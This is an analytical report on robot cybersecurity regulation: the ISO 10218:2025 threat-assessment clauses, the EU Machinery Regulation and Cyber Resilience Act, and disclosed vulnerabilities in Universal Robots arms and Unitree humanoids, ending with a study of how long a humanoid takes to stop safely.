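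The phrase "security risk" is ambiguous. Almost any networked robot has some security risk, so on a literal reading nearly every manufacturer would have to take the measures. Given the foreword, the committee more likely meant a security risk that affects safety, in which case a manufacturer who finds no danger to people has nothing further to do. It is also unclear whether the condition covers all the measures or only encryption. A robot must always have a login if the condition covers only encryption, but if it covers everything, a manufacturer could omit the login after an assessment that finds no relevant risk.

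### Who makes the assessment and who checks it

The manufacturer assesses the robot, and the integrator assesses the finished application. Nelson Shea points out that many companies buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and often think Part 2 does not apply to them. It does, because its requirements apply to whoever does the integration. A workshop with 15 employees that sets up its own cobot therefore has to do a cyber threat assessment, even if nobody there has done one before.

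Part 2 does not seem to prescribe a cybersecurity method. ISO lists 39 documents whose content is at least partly required by Part 2. They cover subjects such as lighting, lasers, hot surfaces and the colours of safety signs, but none is a cybersecurity standard. According to ELE Times, the new edition mentions IEC TS 63074, a specification on security and machine safety. Since it is not among the 39, it can only be a recommendation for integrators.

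The standard apparently sets no minimum security level, so it does not specify how capable an attacker the robot must withstand. It does set a numerical limit for random failures. The 2011 edition normally required duplicate channels, and the committee member from Analog Devices describes years of debate about removing this rule. The committee replaced it with a limit of 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours, or one in about 258 years of continuous running.

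The handbook requirements for safety and cybersecurity differ in the same way. For each safety function, the manufacturer must state the Performance Level or Safety Integrity Level, the failure rate and other figures, which the integrator can use to calculate the reliability of the whole application. For cybersecurity, the manufacturer describes the protective functions in words, and these descriptions are hard to combine or compare.

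Chapter 6 of Part 1 also requires the manufacturer to verify and validate its own design against the requirements. An informative (non-binding) annex of nearly 19 pages suggests a method for each requirement. One of these methods is to review the risk assessment. A reviewer can confirm that the assessment exists and is consistent, but someone has to attack the robot to learn whether it resists an attack. Hartmann and colleagues do not mention any requirement for such a test, or for an outside body to examine the assessment. ISO standards generally leave it to laws and customers to decide who must certify a product.

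### The companion documents

An assessor who wants more guidance can turn to several other documents.

The IEC 62443 series is the most detailed of these, with separate parts for component makers, integrators and plant operators. One part describes how to divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them and choose a target security level for each zone. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means and general skills, Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and Level 4 covers those who also have large resources and strong motivation. ISO 10218 has no such scale for attackers, but a plant using IEC 62443 has to choose its own level, and the series is not specifically about injuries.

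IEC TS 63074:2023 applies the ideas of IEC 62443 to threats and vulnerabilities that could stop a machine's safety functions from working. It is probably the most useful companion document for a robot maker, because it helps the assessor trace a vulnerability to the safety function that depends on the vulnerable part. It refers to IEC 62443 for the technical measures.

ISO/TR 22100-4, the 2018 guidance for machine makers, is a more basic introduction and, as a technical report, contains no requirements.

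ISO is also preparing *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026), which will give guidance on Part 2 itself. The project began in October 2024, before the new edition came out, and reached committee draft in March 2026. The committee member from Analog Devices expects the document to expand on the "limited information on cyber security" in ISO 10218. It too will be a technical report, so it can explain the clause but not make it stricter.

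### Testing the clauses on known flaws

A rough test of the new clauses is whether an honest assessment under them would have found the flaws that researchers have published since 2017. The affected products came from before the new edition or from the transition to it, so the flaws do not show that the clauses have failed.

A cybersecurity assessment would almost certainly have found that the Universal Robots controller and its Dashboard Server lacked logins. These were known properties of the product, and an assessor would only have had to list the network services and check who could use each one. The missing logins are also clearly a safety problem, since a stranger could make the arm move.

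The problem with the stored safety limits would have taken an assessor more work to identify, because it required knowing that the main computer held the limits and that the safety electronics would load whatever it supplied. The manufacturer's engineers know such details, but an integrator usually does not, which is a good reason to have an assessment in Part 1 as well as Part 2. The checksum requirement would not have helped, because IOActive changed the settings and kept the recorded checksum.

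The Dashboard Server flaw of 2026, which let strangers run commands on the robot's operating system, is different because it was a programming mistake. A threat assessment covers types of attack, not every line of code, so it would probably have missed this one. Careful development and outside testing are more likely to catch such mistakes. A good assessor would still assume that somebody will eventually take over the main computer, and would ask whether the safety functions would keep working when that happens.

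A manufacturer that considers its safety functions independent of the main computer, as Universal Robots does, could conclude that taking over the computer creates no safety risk. The clause might then require no further measures, even if nobody outside the company had tested whether the safety functions are independent.

ABB used similar reasoning in 2017 when it replied that the pendant's false display was not part of the safety system. That argument would be much weaker in a threat assessment for an arm without a fence. A manufacturer usually doesn't know whether its arm will be used with a fence or without one.

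### When the assessor assumes an isolated network

An assessor could also avoid most of these problems by assuming that no attacker can reach the robot. Universal Robots wrote in 2022 that its older arms are designed for networks with firewalls and trusted users. If a manufacturer starts from that description, even a controller without a login may seem acceptable.

The assumption is not dishonest, since engineers design for stated conditions and ISO also excludes temperatures and magnetic fields beyond the manufacturer's specifications. But a worker will probably notice if the robot is operating in freezing temperatures, while few people in a factory would notice that a new router has connected the robot's network to the office network.

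Part 2 partly corrects for this, because the integrator makes a second assessment and can look at the actual network. If the manufacturer specifies in the handbook that the robot needs a firewall, the integrator can install one and tell the user to maintain it. Done properly, this means somebody has checked the manufacturer's assumption.

Security can fail if the manufacturer and the integrator each rely on the other for it, or if both do their work well but the network changes after they have left. Requiring the handbook to list the necessary updates helps the user when the network changes, but only if someone at the factory reads it. The clauses also give the user instructions but do not require the user to repeat the assessment.

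Malware can reach a robot even when its network is properly isolated. The spyware on the KUKA controller arrived on a USB device, and a visiting technician's laptop can carry malware past any firewall. An assessor who writes only "isolated network" therefore leaves out some of the more likely routes.

### Light robots, excluded robots and older robots

To place a light, slow arm in Class I, the manufacturer has to measure its force using a test described in an annex. All other robots belong to Class II. The safety functions of a Class I arm may have a lower Performance Level than those of a Class II robot.

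The reasoning is that a weak arm does little harm when a safety function fails. An adversary could undermine this reasoning by speeding up an arm that only a software setting keeps slow. In the collision model of ISO/TS 15066, force is proportional to speed, so an arm that hits with 50 newtons at 250 mm per second would hit with about 200 newtons at 1,000 mm per second. The specification's limit for a clamped hand is 140 newtons. An assessor should therefore check whether the motors or the software keep a Class I arm slow. Hartmann and colleagues report no difference between the classes in the cybersecurity requirements.

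The standard excludes military, police, medical and household robots, and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A cobot that packs boxes in a factory is covered, but the same arm serving coffee in a shopping centre is not, although it may be easier for a stranger to reach. For an arm on a mobile platform, Part 2 covers the arm but not the hazards of driving. These clauses would therefore do little to make the MiR-100 safer, because its main hazard is driving into people. Researchers were able to disable its obstacle stop because its factory password had not been changed.

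The new edition will also take time to reach factories. European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to BSI, and Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to disappear around then. Until then, manufacturers can still sell robots built to the older edition. Robots already installed may stay in use for many years, and the new edition does not add protections such as a login to them.

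The US version of the standard, R15.06-2025, combines both parts in one document "with no national deviations", according to Intertek's *ISO 10218 Update*. American integrators therefore get the same cybersecurity clauses and the same gaps. Canada planned its own adoption as Z434.

### Whether a short clause is enough

The best argument for a short clause is that security changes faster than safety standards do. Fourteen years passed between the last two editions of ISO 10218. In 2021, about halfway through the revision, the internet's standards body withdrew two widely used encryption protocols, TLS 1.0 and 1.1. A list of approved protocols copied into an early draft could have been out of date before publication. IEC 62443 already covers security in detail, and a committee of robot specialists would probably not have improved on it.

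There was also disagreement about whether the standard should cover cybersecurity or leave it to a separate discipline, a question that is "always controversial" for safety standards, according to ELE Times. The committee member from Analog Devices wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443 but called the result good. Including any cybersecurity requirement was an achievement for a committee that needed agreement from many countries and competing manufacturers.

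A short clause can still be demanding. For failure rates, ISO 10218 refers to ISO 13849-1 for the calculation method and states which level the robot must reach. The committee could have done the same for cybersecurity by citing IEC 62443 and setting a minimum level. The reference would have stayed current if it was undated, because under ISO's rules an undated reference always means the latest edition of the cited document.

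A minimum security level would have had drawbacks. A fenced welding robot and a cobot at a shared bench do not need the same protection, and small integrators would have had to pay for expertise they lack. Universal Robots is aiming for only Level 1 with its newest platform by 2027, so requiring even Level 2 might have kept a leading product off the market for a time. These are reasons to choose the level carefully, or to set it only for the functions that can change safety parameters, but not to let the manufacturer alone decide how much security is enough.

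Hartmann and colleagues are more positive. They describe the new edition as a comprehensive framework and expect little disruption, because leading manufacturers had followed the drafts and already met many of the requirements. "Comprehensive" seems fair for mechanical design and collaborative applications, but too generous for the cybersecurity clause, which takes up only part of a page. The transition may be easy partly because this clause requires little. In her own guide to the new edition, Nelson Shea covers cybersecurity in one sentence but discusses lifting forces and additional axes at some length.

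The European Union's new machinery regulation puts more emphasis on cybersecurity than the directive it replaces, and the committee member from Analog Devices was not sure whether ISO 10218 already needs another revision as a result.

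## European law on machinery and connected products

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. European Union law governs which machines companies may sell there, and ISO's 2018 guidance used the 2006 Machinery Directive to explain why designers need not treat attacks as foreseeable misuse. The directive's successor, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), explicitly requires protection against attackers and applies from 20 January 2027.

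There is no overlap period between the old directive and the Regulation. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the directive covers machines placed on the market up to and including 19 January, and the Regulation covers those placed on the market after that. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for almost all connected products, including robots.

### Protection against corruption

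Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which are the legal minimum for a machine's design. Section 1.1.9 is about "corruption", meaning unwanted changes to software, data or signals, and contains these requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for the machine's compliance, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
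- Hardware that gives access to this software needs the same protection.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

A cobot's speed and force limits are surely critical data in this sense, since the arm could injure someone without them. The word "intentional" means that a checksum alone, which IOActive bypassed in simulation, would hardly be adequate protection.

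The duty to collect evidence could help after an accident, because a log could show when a speed limit changed. But the section does not explicitly require the log to be tamper-proof, and an intruder who controls the main computer may be able to erase it.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires a second log, which covers interventions and new versions of the safety software and must stay enabled for five years after each upload. The log is only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker's employer might not be able to use it.

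### Malicious attempts and foreseeable misuse

Where "appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

The Regulation keeps the older concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse and, like ISO 12100, ties it to readily predictable human behaviour. The general risk assessment still covers only intended use and this kind of misuse. Like the ISO committee, the legislators addressed attackers in particular requirements without changing the general concept of risk.

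Under the directive, a manufacturer could argue that an intruder raising a robot's speed limit was a criminal matter that the design did not have to address. From January 2027, the manufacturer has to consider whether such an attempt is foreseeable and, if so, whether the control system can withstand it.

The Regulation does not define "malicious attempt" or "third party". An outside hacker is clearly a third party, but a resentful employee may not be. This probably does not matter, because the protection against intentional corruption in section 1.1.9 applies regardless of who is responsible.

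"Reasonably foreseeable" is harder to interpret. Attacks through a missing login or a factory password are now foreseeable, since researchers have published several examples. So are attacks through a flaw already reported in the manufacturer's product. An attack by a government that has spent months looking for an unknown flaw is much less clearly foreseeable. The Regulation has no scale of attackers like the four security levels of IEC 62443, so courts and authorities may have to decide case by case. The attacks on industrial controllers in 2026 will make it harder for manufacturers to call such attempts unforeseeable.

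A manufacturer might also reply that its robot is meant for an isolated network, as Universal Robots has done for its older arms. The Regulation leaves some room for this argument, because the requirements apply only when a hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresees "or in foreseeable abnormal situations", but a badly configured firewall seems to be such a situation.

The Regulation also keeps the ISO 12100 order of priority, with design first and instructions last. A manufacturer that could have built in a login should therefore not just instruct users to install a firewall instead.

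### What a manufacturer has to show

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the machine meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and give an authority the source code if the authority needs it to check compliance.

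A robot arm is partly completed machinery, so it gets a declaration of incorporation instead of a CE mark for machinery. Its manufacturer must still meet the requirements relevant to the arm. The integrator becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and must show that it complies. The same applies to a company that builds a machine for its own use, so a workshop with 15 employees that installs its own cobot is also a manufacturer under European law.

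For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Manufacturers may assess products in Part B themselves only if they follow suitable standards covering all the relevant requirements. The annex lists several kinds of saw and press but not industrial robots, so a company can declare that an ordinary robot cell withstands foreseeable attacks without independent testing.

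Part B of the list includes some of the equipment used around a robot, such as devices that detect people (a laser scanner, for example) and logic units that ensure safety functions (such as a safety controller sold separately). If no suitable standard covers the security of these products, their manufacturers must have a notified body assess them. A scanner may therefore get an outside security assessment even though the robot connected to it does not.

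The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, confirms this reading. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire but do not cover the new requirements. Manufacturers can add a supplementary certificate for security, AI or both.

### Learned safety components

Part A covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour. It also covers machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, examine each machine, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system.

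Whether this rule applies depends on what the learned software does. A self-evolving neural network that recognises people in camera images and slows the robot when they approach needs an outside assessment because it performs a safety function. In another robot, a learned policy (a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements) might move the arm while conventional electronics limit the arm's speed and force. Part A does not apply to that policy because it does not ensure a safety function, even though it decides where the arm goes.

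Even without an outside assessment, self-evolving control systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but many networks stop changing once training ends, and manufacturers may argue that these do not evolve. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation, but according to the European Commission's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025), the text on AI-powered safety functions was still unfinished in November 2025.

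The assessment procedures apply to finished machinery and separately sold safety components, but not to partly completed machinery such as a robot arm. If a manufacturer sells an arm with a learned safety function built in, the duty to involve a notified body seems to fall on the integrator, who probably knows far less than the manufacturer about how the network was trained.

### The AI Act after the omnibus

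The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied directly to AI safety components in machinery that needed an outside assessment. Their manufacturers would have had to comply with two sets of rules. The EU changed this with an "omnibus", a law that amends several others to simplify them, which came into force on 27 July 2026. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German occupational safety and standards commission KAN describes the machinery amendment as a late addition that remained contentious for a long time.

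Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on robustness and attacks by third parties. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

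The omnibus left the Machinery Regulation's own rules in place. From January 2027, a notified body must assess any self-evolving safety component, up to 18 months before the more detailed AI requirements have to apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

### Harmonised standards

Annex III sets out what manufacturers must achieve but rarely how. Its phrase "adequately protected", for example, could mean a password or a cryptographic signature. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the detail. The Commission lists them in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

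Authorities presume that a machine that follows a listed standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. They can still act if the machine turns out to be dangerous. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow it must justify its own solution.

The Commission can write common specifications with the same effect if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also create the presumption for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, as far as it covers them.

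About 800 harmonised standards supported the old directive. The Commission wants to carry over the vast majority, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) from CECE, the European association of construction equipment manufacturers. Where a standard does not cover a new requirement, such as cybersecurity, the Commission will list it with a restriction. In April the Commission expected to publish the first list in the third quarter of 2026.

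ISO 10218:2025 appears to be a European standard as well as a global one. It has a March 2027 deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards, and such deadlines normally follow adoption by CEN, the European standards body. Hartmann and colleagues, however, describe it as a global document "without mandatory regional endorsement", unlike the 2011 edition, which they say was a European harmonised standard with an annex linking it to European law. The new edition creates a presumption of conformity only if a separate decision lists it, and the Commission's minutes do not mention such a decision.

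Listing the robot standard might not help much with security. The standard requires a threat assessment but sets no minimum level of protection, and the Commission is restricting listings where standards leave gaps. A robot manufacturer will probably need a second standard for section 1.1.9.

That standard is meant to be EN 50742, on protection against corruption. The public inquiry on the draft ended in February 2026. At the April meeting, the standards bodies called it a top priority, aimed to publish it in October and hoped the Commission would list it before January 2027. Publication alone does not create the presumption of conformity, and even on that schedule manufacturers would have had only about three months to redesign their products.

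Every laser scanner or safety controller that falls under Part B needs an outside assessment as long as no listed standard covers its security, so notified bodies could have a heavy workload.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation mostly concerns the machine's condition when the manufacturer sells it. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, adds duties that continue after the sale.

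A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. If this rule had applied in 2020, the outdated open-source software in Universal Robots' controllers would have been a problem for the company. The manufacturer must also list its software's components in a software bill of materials, so that it can tell when a newly discovered flaw affects its product.

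The manufacturer must then fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, which lasts at least five years unless the product will be in use for less time. The period should be longer for products expected to last longer, as most industrial robots are. Security updates are normally free. The manufacturer must deliver them separately from new functions where technically feasible, which should make factories less worried that an update will disrupt a working robot program. The manufacturer must also have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from researchers.

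The reporting duties apply to vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and to severe incidents affecting the product's security. The manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of one to send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

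A national team can delay passing a report on to other countries, for example because sharing it might help attackers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025) sets out when security reasons justify a delay.

These duties would improve the limited record of attacks on robots, but only for attacks that someone recognises. They would not have covered the Dashboard Server flaw of 2026 unless an attacker had used it. The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine does not comply must correct it and, if the machine endangers people, immediately inform the authorities. A flaw that let a stranger change a force limit could trigger this duty before anyone had exploited the flaw.

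### Two laws for one robot

A cobot sold in 2028 will have to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. If a researcher finds that anyone on the factory network can change the arm's speed limit, the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to ask whether the control system was adequately protected when the arm was sold. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to supply a fix and, if attackers are already using the flaw, to report it within a day. Ransomware that only stops the arm falls mainly under the Cyber Resilience Act, since it creates no danger to people.

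According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, meeting its security requirements could help a manufacturer comply with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate this. Complying with the Machinery Regulation is less likely to satisfy the Act, because the Regulation does not require a support period or a list of software components.

Both laws usually let manufacturers assess the security of their own robots. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act put robot controllers in a class of products that needed independent assessment, but the final Act left them out of that class.

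| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the security requirements and outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties in the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Detailed AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation |

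The AI omnibus did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date. A separate proposal, described in the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)*, also amends the Regulation, but it deals with digital paperwork and common specifications. Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on it by late May 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026).

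Robots already at work are largely outside both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties cover products sold before December 2027, but its duty to provide updates does not, unless someone substantially modifies the product. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. Connecting an old robot to the office network can increase the risk of an attack, but it would rarely meet the second condition. A factory could therefore expose a robot from 2015 to attackers without anyone having to reassess it under the Regulation.

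### The dispute over the timetable

CECIMO, the European machine tool association, and other industry associations have asked to postpone the security requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), they argued that the standards would arrive too late, that nobody had explained what the required logs should contain, and that manufacturers would have to redesign and document their products twice within eleven months.

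The associations estimated the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common design behind a range of machines. About €1.2 million of this is for six full-time employees over two years. They put the extra cost of duplicated work at €5 million for certain manufacturers, but the components they list do not add up to that figure, so it is unclear how they reached it. They also call 70% of the costs "generic and unavoidable". If so, a later date would delay most of the expense without removing it.

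An earlier version of the request also sought at least two more years before outside assessment of self-evolving safety components became compulsory. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* that the 2026 version dropped this demand without explanation, and suggests that the associations may have wanted to improve their chances on cybersecurity.

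The European Trade Union Confederation opposed both delays. According to IBF, it replied that the hazards of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had not prepared since the new requirements were announced would not do so with more time. In a statement published as CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, it also pointed out that notified bodies can be accredited without harmonised standards.

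The Commission told the April 2026 meeting that it was following the negotiations on two omnibus laws and that "no delay is foreseen to be endorsed". It preferred to speed up work on the standards. When a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standards were late, the Commission only took note.

The industry's complaint about the standards is reasonable, because small integrators need a standard to follow, even if large manufacturers can work out what adequate protection means. The case for postponing the requirements themselves is weaker. The Regulation was adopted in June 2023, three and a half years before it applies, and companies can add logins and protect safety settings before the wording of EN 50742 is final.

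### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for factory robots. Federal workplace law makes employers mainly responsible for protecting workers from recognised serious hazards, and the workplace safety agency has no specific regulation for robots. The American edition of the robot standard contains the same cybersecurity clauses as ISO 10218:2025, but it is generally voluntary. Manufacturers may follow it because customers demand it or to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. American factories may still benefit from the European rules, since a company that sells the same arm on both continents has little reason to build a less secure version for the United States.

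## The Unitree humanoid robots and the standards for legged machines

Walking robots are reaching workplaces before ISO has finished an industrial safety standard for them. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells several, including the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The G1 costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

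Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in these robots at least four times. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, the firm that took apart the Universal Robots arms, said researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable (IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025)). Other makers' robots may be no more secure.

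### Takeover by short-range radio

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the first of these flaws on 20 September 2025. It let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of the computer in a Go2, B2, G1 or H1. The flaw affected both two-legged and four-legged models because they share firmware (NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025)). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists its severity as 7.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

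Makris and Finisterre also warned that the attack could spread by itself, because a hijacked robot could find and take over others within range. This was an inference, since the demonstration they published only restarts a robot, but it was plausible because every affected robot had both the radio and the flaw.

The two researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. The published part of the statement doesn't identify the fixes or the versions that would include them. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch Bluetooth off, but added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing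 a Go2 and had not replied to the researchers' warning.

### Altered firmware

Manufacturers usually fix such flaws with new firmware, so a robot has to be able to detect altered updates. In February 2026 the US vulnerability database published a report that Unitree's robots could not do this reliably (NIST (2026)). The company had encrypted its updates, but outsiders could obtain the key material and use it to alter an update, which the robot would still accept. The weakness seemed to affect every model Unitree was selling at the time.

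The report also stated that nobody had publicly documented a way to put altered firmware on a robot without the owner's knowledge. An attacker would therefore have had to combine the broken safeguard with something else, such as tricking the owner into installing the file. The database entry lists no fix. A cryptographic signature would solve this problem, because the robot would hold no secret key.

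The US government shared the concern about updates. *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that the United States had banned sales of Chinese humanoids and that its fears included hijacking, data theft and altered updates.

### The disclosure of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, who had studied the G1 for about three months, disclosed two more flaws. Either one gave an intruder full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. An intruder could exploit the first from the robot's local network, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates it 8.7 out of 10 for severity. An intruder could exploit the second just by being nearby, without pairing or a password (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). Both records cover firmware up to version 1.5.2 on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from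 the basic G1. Nobody has confirmed whether other models have the same flaws.

Laflamme went further than Makris and Finisterre by testing whether the attack could pass from one robot to another. He used two G1s in one room, so the test is weak evidence of how far an infection would spread. The infection would keep growing only if each hijacked robot reached, on average, more than one other vulnerable robot before somebody noticed. That might happen in a warehouse with dozens of G1s, but it is unlikely in a laboratory with only one.

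Laflamme also warned that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks, and that a robot of this weight could seriously hurt a child. This follows from the control he obtained, but the published accounts describe no test of it.

Unitree responded much better than it had in 2025. It paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty for the two flaws, and he called the collaboration close to ideal, according to Paganini. The nearby attack had relied partly on a Unitree cloud service that did not check whether a user owned the robot. Unitree added this check before the disclosure, which broke the exact method Laflamme had used to spread the attack. An intruder now needs an account linked to the target robot or must already have its key (The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026)).

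The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. In late August The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that removed them. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026)), and as of 4 December there was no independent confirmation.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), published on 24 October, describes another flaw, a critical vulnerability in the Go2 with a severity score of 9.4 and no known exploitation.

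Other robot makers, like Unitree, leave owners unsure whether flaws have been fixed. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots and AI software on 2 December. The group had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 flaws in robots (about 50%), compared with 90% of flaws in AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

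### Which standard applies

No single standard fully covers a G1 working in a factory. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public, but not the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes machines that have to balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO gave these gaps as the reason for a new standard, ISO 25785-1.

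Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power" (ISO). It addresses only manufacturers, and a separate second part for integrators will follow.

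The published scope of ISO 25785-1 includes intended use and misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but does not mention attacks. ISO's 2018 guidance would place attacks outside such a scope. However, ISO 10218-2:2025 has similar wording and still contains a cybersecurity clause, so the finished ISO 25785-1 may have one too. Leaving it out would be strange after the disclosures about Unitree.

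If the same G1 greets visitors in a shopping centre, it is a service robot, and ISO 13482 applies. The current edition dates from 2014, and a revision that reached the final draft stage in July 2025 (ISO) was still awaiting approval in June 2026. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a summary from a company that sells the text, lists protection against unauthorised access and cyber threats among the requirements. This is more explicit than the published scope of ISO 25785-1, but the summary does not specify how strong the protection must be or who checks it.

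In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

China, where Unitree is based, is trying to write standards while it deploys robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. Two months earlier it had helped launch a programme that aims to build the capacity to deploy humanoids at the 10,000-unit scale by the end of 2026 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December the ministry consulted on plans for nine mandatory standards. One covers ethics, but the report names only two of the other eight, on electrical and mechanical safety, so it is unclear whether any deals with attackers.

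The European Union's Machinery Regulation will probably apply to most humanoids from January 2027. It requires machines to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, and humanoid manufacturers will have to meet that requirement without a finished standard for balancing robots.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Almost every safety function of a robot arm ends in a stop. In the simplest kind, Stop Category 0, switches cut the power and the arm comes to rest, after which it stays safe without electricity or software. A walking robot that loses power falls over, and a falling 41 kg machine can injure anyone next to it. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as the balancing software keeps working.

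Researchers at Siemens, the German automation company, tried to find out how much of a humanoid's stop existing methods can certify. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, had a G1 EDU carry a small cube around a partly enclosed cell measuring 3 m by 1.5 m. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. A safety controller then told the robot by radio to stop. The steps took these times:

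| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| The safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 |
| The controller runs its program | 15–40 |
| The command crosses the wireless link | 30–39, with a limit of 192 |
| The robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which seems to assume a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. With the permitted delay of 192 milliseconds, it is nearly 1.3 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers about 1.8 m in the first case and 2.0 m in the second, so the light curtain has to be at least that far from the robot. The distance must be greater if the robot is walking towards the person.

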